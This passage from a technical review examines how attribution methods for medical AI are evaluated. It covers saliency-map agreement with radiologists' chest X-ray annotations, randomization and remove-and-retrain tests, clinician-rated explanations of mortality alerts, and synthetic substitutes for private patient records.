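A longer study by the same group, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), covers eight methods and adds pneumothorax, a lung collapsed by air in the chest. The test sets had 601 images with pneumonia and 246 with pneumothorax. The researchers compared the methods with networks trained specifically to locate the findings, and with the average of all the annotations in the training and validation data, a single map used for every test image.

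| AUPRC | Pneumothorax (outlines) | Pneumonia (boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best attribution method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst | 0.024 | 0.160 |

For pneumonia, the average map beat every method except XRAI. For pneumothorax, it beat four methods and did not differ significantly from three. This map contains no information about the network or the patient, so an attribution can match expert annotations this well just by highlighting where disease usually appears.

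The longer study used a stricter randomization test. A method passed if its maps for the trained and fully randomized networks were less similar than the trained network's maps for two different images. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. XRAI failed on both, despite agreeing best with the experts. Its maps still matched the annotations significantly better with the trained network than with a random one, so they depend on the weights to some extent. On pneumonia, however, SmoothGrad and smoothed integrated gradients matched the boxes better when the weights were random.

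Arun and colleagues also trained the same kind of network twice and compared the maps each method produced for the two networks. On pneumothorax, XRAI's maps were the most similar, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical, and SmoothGrad's were the least similar, at 0.18. Consistency is convenient for users but weak evidence of quality. Two accurate networks may use different evidence, and faithful maps should then differ. A method that largely ignores the networks' weights will also look consistent.

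Qiu tested the effect of position more directly. He turned each attribution into a box, then moved the box, without resizing it, to a random place or to the centre of the image. Class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the best of these controls on only two to four of seven findings in ChestX-ray14, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Radiologists beat the best control on four to seven. For enlarged hearts, a control box passed a lenient overlap threshold every time. Leaving out that finding lowered the average accuracy of class activation maps from 0.49 to 0.42.

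### How well do radiologists agree with each other?

Saporta and colleagues asked three more radiologists to locate the same findings in CheXlocalize's 668 test images. The human benchmark is how well these three agreed with the two radiologists who drew the reference outlines. Of the seven attribution methods, Grad-CAM generally came closest to this benchmark, but its intersection over union was still 27% lower on average, and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower. The comparison used only images where the network had also detected the finding, so missed diagnoses did not lower the scores.

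The gap was widest for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's overlap was 76% lower. In general, Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and complex shapes. Saporta and colleagues suspect that low resolution is part of the cause, because the method enlarges a 14-by-14-cell map to an image about 2,000 pixels wide.

The radiologists' overlap with the reference was modest, averaging at most 0.72 (for enlarged hearts), because doctors use their judgement about where a blurred finding ends. They agreed more on a finding's rough location. For four findings, the point they chose as most representative fell inside the reference outline over 90% of the time. An attribution with an overlap of 0.6 may therefore match the reference as well as another expert would.

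A method can still agree with an expert's annotation more closely than other experts do. On consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's overlap was 56% higher than the radiologists'. *CheXseg* (2021) reports a lead of 156% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, for a model trained partly on expert outlines. Such a model may have learned how generously the reference radiologists draw, so its lead doesn't necessarily mean it is better at finding disease.

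The ceiling also depends on what experts mark. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, pairs of radiologists drew boxes around the heart and lungs with an average overlap of 0.92. Gaze is less informative. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting other radiologists' gaze from one radiologist's gaze. The AUROC falls to 0.56 after correcting for the parts of the image that radiologists look at in every case. Measures of human agreement therefore need to control for position, as evaluations of attributions do.

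Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, used CheXlocalize to test language models that accept images. They laid an 8-by-8 grid over each X-ray, named a finding that was present and asked the model which cell showed it most prominently. An answer counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the expert's outline of the finding.

| | Average hit rate over nine findings |
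|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Convolutional network with Grad-CAM | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from Saporta and colleagues, who scored single points instead of cells, so the comparison is approximate. Position affects these scores too. GPT-4 consistently placed enlarged hearts in the middle of the image and scored 89.1% on them, while GPT-5 varied its answers more and scored 72.0%. Most of GPT-5's misses were plausible, and only 6.3% of its answers pointed to the wrong part of the body for the finding.

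These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. They measure whether a model can locate a named disease, so they are not attribution scores. A model might locate a lesion correctly and still base its own diagnosis on something else.

### Four possibilities behind one score

A score against annotations depends on both the model and the attribution method:

| | Attribution points to the marked region | Attribution points elsewhere |
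|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the marked region** | faithful, good score | unfaithful, bad score |
| **Model uses something else** | unfaithful, good score | possibly faithful, bad score |

An agreement score measures how closely an explanation matches the expert's annotation, but it doesn't show whether the explanation reflects what the model used. Saporta and colleagues consider it difficult, if not impossible, to tell from a poor score alone whether the model, the explanation method or both are at fault. Good agreement is ambiguous too, because a misleading method can highlight the lesion while the model ignores it.

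Suppose an X-ray is divided into 100 equal squares. A radiologist labels 10 of them as pneumonia, and a hospital's marker covers 2 other squares in a corner. The hospital treats many pneumonia patients, so the network has learned to predict pneumonia from the marker alone. A faithful attribution gives the marker's squares a score of 1 and all others 0. It misses in the pointing game, has none of its mass inside the label and gets an AUROC of 0.49, slightly worse than chance. An attribution that highlights only the 10 labeled squares gets a perfect score on all three measures, even though it is completely wrong about this network.

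The same ambiguity affects real results. In CheXlocalize, the network detected medical devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's hit rate for them was only 0.357. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may miss thin tubes, or the network may infer the devices from other signs. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube suggests pneumothorax because it is the usual treatment, though much of the tube may lie outside the outlined area. A network could also link pneumonia to portable X-ray machines, whose use suggests that a patient is in hospital.

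Qiu's own method, PACE, shows that agreement with the boxes can improve while faithfulness to the classifier gets worse. PACE multiplies a class activation map by a second map, which shows how unusual each patch looks compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network and does not depend on the classifier's prediction. In an exploratory analysis, PACE matched the boxes better than class activation maps did, but of the three methods compared, it agreed least with how much covering each patch changed the classifier's output. Qiu acknowledges that he made all the design choices using the same boxes he scored against, so the gain in overlap may be overstated.

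### Words that readers marked

The best-known benchmark of this kind for text is ERASER, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published in 2020. It combines seven datasets in which people marked rationales, the words or sentences that justify an answer, for tasks such as judging film reviews or checking claims against Wikipedia. In some datasets, annotators had marked enough evidence to support the answer but not all of it, so an attribution to an equally good but unmarked sentence would count as an error. The researchers therefore collected more complete rationales for part of the test data.

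ERASER measures a rationale's agreement with human annotations separately from its effect on the model. It uses two removal tests to measure that effect. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the rationale is deleted, and sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 without the rationale and 0.85 with the rationale alone, comprehensiveness is 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

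Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, applied such tests to human rationales and found that the rationales do not necessarily score well. One possible reason is redundancy, since a hostile review usually remains hostile without its two harshest sentences. Another is that the edited texts are unlike the training data, a common problem with removal tests. Either way, disagreement with a human rationale is weak evidence that an attribution is unfaithful, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's case against using human labels to test faithfulness.

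### Does agreement measure usefulness?

Defenders of annotation-based tests can reply that clinicians need help finding the lesion, not a description of the network, and that a heat map that agrees with radiologists provides that help. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* offers some support. Three radiologists read 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But some of the improvement may come from seeing the same images twice.

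Networks trained to locate lesions did better than attribution methods in both of Arun and colleagues' tests, and the researchers recommend using those networks when the goal is to find the lesion. The main advantage of attribution methods is that they require less annotation, since a classifier can be trained with only a diagnosis for each image and no lesion outlines.

Clinicians may also want to check the model. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes heat maps as a way for physicians to see whether a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. For this use, the heat map must be faithful to the model. Only the attribution that scores badly against the annotations can show a doctor that the network relies on the hospital marker.

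In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a plausible map indicates a correct prediction. They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and applied them to images from that dataset and from hospitals in California and Vietnam. Images from new patients come without expert outlines, so they measured plausibility more loosely, as the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers.

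For the convolutional network, this measure separated correct from false alarms with an AUROC of 0.48 on the original collection, 0.49 in California and 0.62 in Vietnam. The network's own confidence scored higher on all three, between 0.61 and 0.69. In Vietnam, 57% of the network's alarms were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it to 50%. Adding plausibility to an error detector based on confidence raised its AUROC by at most 0.011, even at the upper end of the margin of error.

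The maps for false alarms were usually as plausible as those for correct alarms, because misleading evidence also tends to lie in the chest. These results don't rule out that closer agreement with an expert's outline would be more informative, but no outline exists when a doctor needs to be warned of a false alarm. Chapagai and colleagues did not test how doctors would use the maps, but they cite a randomized study in which explanations failed to protect clinicians from a biased model.

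### Training a network to agree

Researchers can also use annotations during training, to push a network towards the regions that experts consider relevant. Faruqui and Dubey do this with boxes from VinDr-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Vietnam. For each image with the disease, they compute a Grad-CAM map, select its highest-scoring half and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = classification loss + α × explanation loss

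explanation loss = 1 − (selected pixels inside the boxes / all selected pixels)

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained 224 networks, covering seven findings, four values of α and eight versions of the loss, one of which had no penalty. Median accuracy stayed fairly stable, and a larger share of the total attribution fell inside the boxes as α rose.

One of the test measures, top saliency precision, is the share of selected pixels that fall inside the boxes. It equals 1 minus the explanation loss, so training had already rewarded the agreement it measures. A good result on new patients would show that the network had learned to produce maps of the required kind, but it would not be independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

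This measure fell as α rose, although training should have improved it. The printed formula may be the reason. It turns the map into zeros and ones, so a small change to the network usually leaves the penalty unchanged and training gets no gradient from it. The code probably used a different version. The measure also has a low maximum when findings are small. If the boxes cover 10% of the image and the map selects 50%, even a perfect map scores only 0.2.

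Another measure counts a box as covered if at least 1% of its pixels are selected. Because half of the map is always selected, even random scores would cover most boxes that span more than a few cells. Faruqui and Dubey note that ordinary training did well on coverage because its maps were diffuse.

Training of this kind may make a network rely on the lungs instead of a hospital marker, but the network can also reduce the penalty by changing only its map. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where each position can combine information from distant parts of the image. A network could detect the marker in the corner, carry that information to positions over the lungs and make its prediction from there. The map would then highlight the lungs and agree with the boxes, even though the prediction still depended on the marker. Erasing the marker and measuring the change in the prediction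 would reveal this, but collecting more boxes from the same radiologists would not.

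## Why are labels scarce in healthcare, and what is used instead?

A radiologist can outline a collapsed lung on an X-ray, but much of a hospital record is a long table of measurements, such as heart rate, urine output and blood tests. Marking the entries that matter in that table is difficult for several reasons, including cost.

Many medical studies aim to discover which measurements are important. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, give the example of a search for genes that indicate a disease, and add that a correct order of importance may not exist. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, mention red cell distribution width, a blood result that predictive models often use although its meaning is poorly understood. If an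 attribution ranked it highly, an expert could not tell whether the ranking was a discovery or an error.

Clinicians' decisions also shape the records. In one of Hardt and colleagues' examples, a normal lung volume of 500 ml was associated with high risk. Doctors more often set ventilators to a fixed volume, commonly 500 ml, in serious cases. An expert relying on medical knowledge would probably label this value unimportant, but a model could well use it.

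Expert time is expensive. Hardt and colleagues asked clinicians to rate explanations of hospital alerts, and the cost limited them to one version of the alert system.

Experts may also disagree, although the direct evidence comes mostly from images, where radiologists' outlines of the same finding overlap only moderately. The evidence for tables is indirect: experts have designed many scores for rating how ill a patient is, and these use different measurements. Meng and colleagues had to combine six to get one list of 37 important features. Custom also influences experts' choices. Clinicians prefer haemoglobin to haematocrit, for instance, although the two are highly correlated.

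Privacy restricts who can label the data. Giles, Hosseini and colleagues (2022) write in *Faking feature importance* that researchers may wait months or years for sensitive data, and that even then only a few people may get access, in a tightly controlled environment. Meng and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database that researchers can access because it contains no names or other identifying details.

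The last obstacle is the size of the data. Meng and colleagues' dataset covers 43,005 intensive care stays, each with 164 variables over 24 hours. That is 3,936 cells per stay and about 169 million in total. At one second per cell, labelling them all would take 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Many cells also don't contain a new measurement. About 40 of the variables, such as age and existing illnesses, stay the same for all 24 hours, and the researchers filled gaps in the others by copying earlier or later values. A single reading of lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, can therefore fill all 24 lactate cells, and it is unclear which of them a label should mark.

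One review found that 81% of papers that called a machine-learning application explainable did not measure the quality of its explanations (cited by Islam, Weber and colleagues in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*).

### Explanations rated by clinicians

Hardt and colleagues obtained labels from clinicians and from a constructed task. They used more than 50,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the same database, to build a system that warns doctors when a patient's risk of dying in hospital rises. They assumed that a doctor has finished rounds 12 hours after admission. The system recalculates the risk every two hours until hour 24 and sends an alert if the risk has grown by at least half and is at least 0.2.

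An explanation of such an alert should identify what has changed since rounds. The researchers therefore adapted integrated gradients to use a baseline that replaces each new result with the last value of the same test before rounds. Suppose a patient's temperature was 98°F at rounds and is now 102°F. The gradient at 102°F may be close to zero because a slightly higher fever hardly changes the risk. But the path from 98°F to 102°F crosses the fever threshold of 100.4°F, where the prediction may change quickly.

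For each alert, every method selected new results from three of about 40 laboratory tests and vital signs. One intensive-care doctor and two medical students rated 40 alerts and more than 800 results in total, presented in random order. They could also see the patients' charts up to the time of rounds. They scored each result from 1 to 5 for how strongly it indicated that the patient had got worse since rounds, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as correct.

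The table shows precision at 3 for these ratings, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows precision at 1 on the constructed kidney injury task. "Recent" methods use only results since rounds, and "change" methods subtract the highest earlier score for the same test.

| Method | Clinicians' ratings | Kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, no-change baseline | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) | 0.55 |
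| Odds ratio, recent | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | 0.53 |
| Odds ratio, change | 0.52 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.40 |
| Rothman index, change | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.63) | 0.44 |
| Step-by-step change in predicted risk | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.50) | 0.47 |
| Attention weights, recent | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 0.30 |
| Plain gradient, recent | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | 0.10 |

Integrated gradients had the highest precision, but its interval overlaps widely with those of the odds ratio and the Rothman index. The odds ratio compares the odds of death when a result falls in a certain range with the odds when it does not, and the Rothman index compares the risk for that range with the risk for an average value. Both are calculated directly from the patient data without using the neural network, so good agreement with the clinicians is not evidence that a method describes the network.

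Hardt and colleagues also used one model to send the alerts and others to generate the explanations, so that alert quality would not affect the comparison. They acknowledge that the explanations may therefore be unfaithful to the alerts. The ratings show which explanations clinicians find convincing, but not why the system sent an alert.

Another limitation is that the labels cover only results that some method selected. An important result that every method missed has no label, so the ratings can measure precision but not recall, AUROC or AUPRC. A new method that selects other results would need new ratings.

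One case shows how difficult the raters' task was. The predicted risk for a patient with suspected sepsis had risen from 62% to 86%. The odds ratio selected a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, and the rater accepted the temperature and the urine output. But the urine output had already been low before rounds, so it was weak evidence of a change. Integrated gradients selected the same urine output and two blood pressures, which were only slightly low in absolute terms but had fallen from 72 to 55 and from 95 to 74. The raters accepted all three results.

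### A medical task with a known answer

For the constructed task, Hardt and colleagues trained models to detect acute kidney injury from the measurements that define it. A patient has the condition if either of these is true:

- creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has risen by at least 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours
- urine output has been below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours

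An attribution is correct if its top-ranked result is any recent creatinine or urine value. A program can check this without a clinician, and the researchers did so for 100 randomly chosen positive cases. The same approach works for real molecules, where a program can compute which atoms form a benzene ring.

Even the best method pointed to one of the two defining measurements in only 55% of cases, but the other 45% of its explanations were not necessarily wrong about the network. The tests also include an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate from creatinine. If a network used this estimate instead of creatinine itself, a faithful attribution would count as an error. The scoring is too lenient in other cases. When a patient meets the definition of kidney injury because creatinine rose, an attribution to a normal urine value still counts as correct.

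The plain gradient performed close to random against the clinicians' ratings but was nearly the best method on the constructed kidney injury task. Results on a constructed task may therefore poorly predict which explanations clinicians will accept, even when the task and the ratings use records from the same hospital.

### Remove and retrain

Meng and colleagues had no labels for their mortality models, so they used a removal test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

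1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every patient.
2. Rank each patient's cells by the size of their scores.
3. Replace the top 10% with an uninformative value, here the average of that cell over the training patients. Do this for the training patients and the test patients.
4. Train a new model on the altered training data and measure its performance on the altered test data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
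6. Plot performance against the share of cells removed and compute the area under the curve.

A small area means performance fell quickly, which suggests that the attribution ranked informative cells first. Without the retraining in step 4, some of the fall could occur because the old model was not trained on altered records. Retraining takes a lot of computation. Meng and colleagues compared 55 combinations of model and ranking at ten levels each, which required about 550 retrained models.

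The table shows the areas under the AUPRC curves, where lower is better. The top row gives each model's AUPRC on the original data. IMV-LSTM is an LSTM with built-in attention weights. AutoInt works on a table that summarises the 24 hours in 409 columns. Gradient methods don't apply to AutoInt because it looks up categories in a table.

| Ranking | AutoInt | LSTM | TCN | Transformer | IMV-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
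| Original data, nothing removed | 0.508 | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.686 | 0.769 |
| Random | 0.401 | 0.615 | 0.605 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.456 | 0.628 | 0.613 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Occlusion | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.684 |
| Integrated gradients | n/a | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.588 | 0.465 |
| SmoothGrad | n/a | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.578 | 0.475 |
| Attention weights | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.533 |
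| Feature ablation | 0.279 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| ArchDetect | 0.251 | 0.369 | 0.446 | 0.379 | 0.382 |

ArchDetect had the smallest area for all five models, and this held when the researchers measured performance by AUROC. Gradient methods clearly beat random rankings on three of the four models where they apply, but only barely on the TCN. Attention weights did better than random rankings but worse than integrated gradients.

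The random row shows how redundant the cells are. On the LSTM, removing cells at random lowers AUPRC only from 0.660 to an average of 0.615, even though that average includes the point where no cells are left. Most of the information must therefore remain until nearly all the cells are removed.

This repetition limits what ROAR can show about the original model. Suppose one lactate measurement fills all 24 lactate cells and the model uses only the last. A faithful attribution gives that cell the whole score. When ROAR removes it, the retrained model uses one of the other 23 copies, and performance doesn't fall. An attribution that spreads its scores over all 24 copies would do better on the test, although it describes the original model less accurately. ROAR therefore comes closer to measuring a property of the data, namely whether the removed cells contain information that no model can recover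 from the rest.

The pattern of removed cells can also reveal the outcome. If an attribution ranks lactate first for patients who die and blood pressure first for those who survive, the new model can predict the outcome from which of the two has been replaced by its average. Performance then stays high, so an informative attribution gets a poor score.

### Is ArchDetect's lead convincing?

ArchDetect starts from a patient whose inputs are all zero, restores one input at a time and measures how much the model's output f changes:

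score of input i = [(f(only input i restored) − f(all zeros)) / xᵢ]²

Most of the other methods that need a baseline used random numbers between 0 and 1 instead of zeros, so differences in the results could come from the baselines as well as the methods. For example, a linear model might have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and a patient's two inputs might both be 0.5. With random baselines of 0.45 and 0.9, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, so the input with the smaller weight ranks first by absolute value. With a baseline of zero, the scores would be 0.25 and 0.15. ArchDetect returns the squared weights, 0.25 and 0.09, with any baseline, because it divides by the distance between the input and the baseline.

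The results for feature ablation and occlusion are further evidence that settings matter. Feature ablation is occlusion of one input at a time, so the two are identical when occlusion's region is a single cell. On the transformer, feature ablation had an area of 0.425, while occlusion had an area of 0.653, which is about the same as random. The difference must come from the size of the region, the baseline or some other setting.

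ArchDetect also misses measurements that matter only in combination. If a model raises the risk only when two measurements are abnormal together, restoring the patient's value for just one of them doesn't change the prediction, so both get a score of zero. ArchDetect's success on ROAR suggests that such combinations matter little for predicting deaths in these data, or that the measurements involved are also informative on their own.

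Meng and colleagues offer two further arguments for ArchDetect's ranking. The first is that it identifies similar features in different models. They compared each model's top 50 of the 164 features. Every pair of lists shared at least 40 features, which is at least 0.667 of the features that appeared in either list. When both models used the hourly data, their lists shared at least 44. Two random lists would share about 15.

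They call this similarity necessary for correctness because the true set of important features is unique. That may be true of the data, but consistency between models is weak evidence of faithfulness, as with the chest X-ray maps. The five models had AUPRCs between 0.508 and 0.769, so they can't all have used the data the same way.

Where the lists differ, Meng and colleagues treat the most accurate model, IMV-LSTM, as the reference. Lactate is in the top 50 for IMV-LSTM but not for the other four models, and Meng and colleagues conclude that the weaker models underestimate it. If those models rely less on lactate, ArchDetect's lower rankings are correct for them.

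Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues tested the common assumption that a more accurate model gives a more valid feature ranking. On synthetic tables with 20 columns whose weights were known, they lowered accuracy by removing either rows or columns. Removing rows disrupted the ranking as accuracy fell, but removing columns left the order of the remaining columns nearly intact, even at an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7. On six medical datasets, only two differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is valid.

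Meng and colleagues also argue that ArchDetect agrees with medical knowledge. In the 2021 version of their study, they reported that the ranking picked out features from one severity score, SAPS-II. In the 2022 version, they combined the features from six scores into a list of 37 and found 26 of them in the top 50 of at least one model. The models' lists together contain 65 features, and a random choice of 65 would include about 15 of the 37, so the overlap is well above chance.

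It is still a test of plausibility, and Meng and colleagues interpret it so that the method would pass with almost any result. They count the 26 matches as support for the method, but suggest that the 11 features it missed and the 39 it added may offer doctors new insights. Some of these 50 mismatches may be discoveries and others errors, but we can't tell which without labels.

The added features include gender, ethnicity, marital status and type of insurance, and their high ranks led Meng and colleagues to examine whether the models treat groups of patients fairly. To help answer that, an attribution has to show that the model uses ethnicity, not just that ethnicity is associated with the outcome. ROAR can't establish this. Changing the recorded ethnicity and comparing the model's predictions would be a more direct check.

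### How reliable are tests without labels?

The best way to check a label-free measure is to run it on a problem where labels exist and see whether it ranks attribution methods in the same order as the labels do. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several studies of this and related kinds, which they say all conclude that many widely used measures are unreliable and give unstable results when the experimental setting changes. They attribute this to the lack of an external reference, and compare the problem to judging how well an algorithm has grouped data when nobody knows the true groups. A review they cite counted more than 400 measures in 41 families.

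Removal tests also disagreed with known answers in two experiments described earlier: Zhang and colleagues' colour-counting network, which was not retrained, and Liu and colleagues' simulated wines, where the model was retrained.

Despite these failures, ROAR's results on patient records have some value. The gap between ArchDetect's 0.369 and the random ranking's 0.615 on the LSTM is large, and redundancy would tend to hide such a gap, not create one. The gap is good evidence that ArchDetect finds cells with information about patients' deaths that the remaining cells can't fully replace, but it doesn't show whether the original model used those cells. Meng and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the true outcome as features were removed, and ArchDetect and feature ablation again did best. This test isn't independent confirmation, because it removes features by the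 same rankings.

### Synthetic copies of private records

Another option is to replace the private records with synthetic ones that resemble them and come with labels. Islam and colleagues propose this for models that predict a number, using data on flight take-off delays. They train a new model on the synthetic data and compute reference attributions to compare with those from SHAP and LIME.

Their reference method, AddCBR, multiplies each input by a weight derived from the model and rescales the products so that they sum to the prediction. For example, with inputs of 10 and 5, weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a prediction of 12, the products are 6 and 2 and the attributions are 9 and 3. This is easy to compute, but it assumes that an input has the same weight in every case. That assumption fails when one input switches another on or off in the model, and a method that described the switch correctly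 would score lower.

Making synthetic data resemble the original can also conflict with protecting privacy. Giles and colleagues studied synthetic data with differential privacy, a formal guarantee that including or excluding any one person's record has only a limited effect on the result. The probability of any result can change by at most a factor of about e^ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise. That factor is 1.1 for an ε of 0.1, which is strong protection, and about 22,000 for an ε of 10.

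Researchers trained random forests on original and synthetic versions of the same data and compared the SHAP rankings. When a table had three features of clearly different importance, the synthetic versions preserved the order even with very strong privacy protection. With 15 features, the rankings matched much less well.

They also tested real data from a US census, a survey of poverty in Costa Rica and a Polish survey on quality of life. With ε below 0.4, rankings from PrivBayes, one of their two generators, were no closer to the originals than those from simple baselines, one of which destroys all relationships between columns by shuffling each column separately. With weak privacy, the synthetic data from both generators did about as well as a random sample of 1% to 10% of the real rows.

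In the poverty survey, features that summarise a whole household, such as its members' years of schooling, lost most of their importance because both generators treated each person as a separate case. Weaker privacy did not solve this problem. Patient records similarly contain many measurements for each patient, and a generator that treated every hour as a separate case would lose trends such as falling blood pressure. Giles and colleagues did not test patient records, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

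The models' predictions degraded less than their importance rankings, so a synthetic copy can pass an accuracy check and still give the wrong ranking. Giles and colleagues recommend comparing the copy with at least a sample of the original data before relying on it. They acknowledge that this may defeat the purpose, since the copy was supposed to remove the need for access to the original data.

This distortion matters less when researchers use the synthetic copy only to compare attribution methods. Labels taken from the rule that generated the synthetic data, or from a model trained on those data, remain correct for the copy even if the privacy noise has changed which features matter, although the results of the comparison may not carry over to real patients. If researchers want to learn which measurements matter for real patients, the distortion makes the labels wrong.
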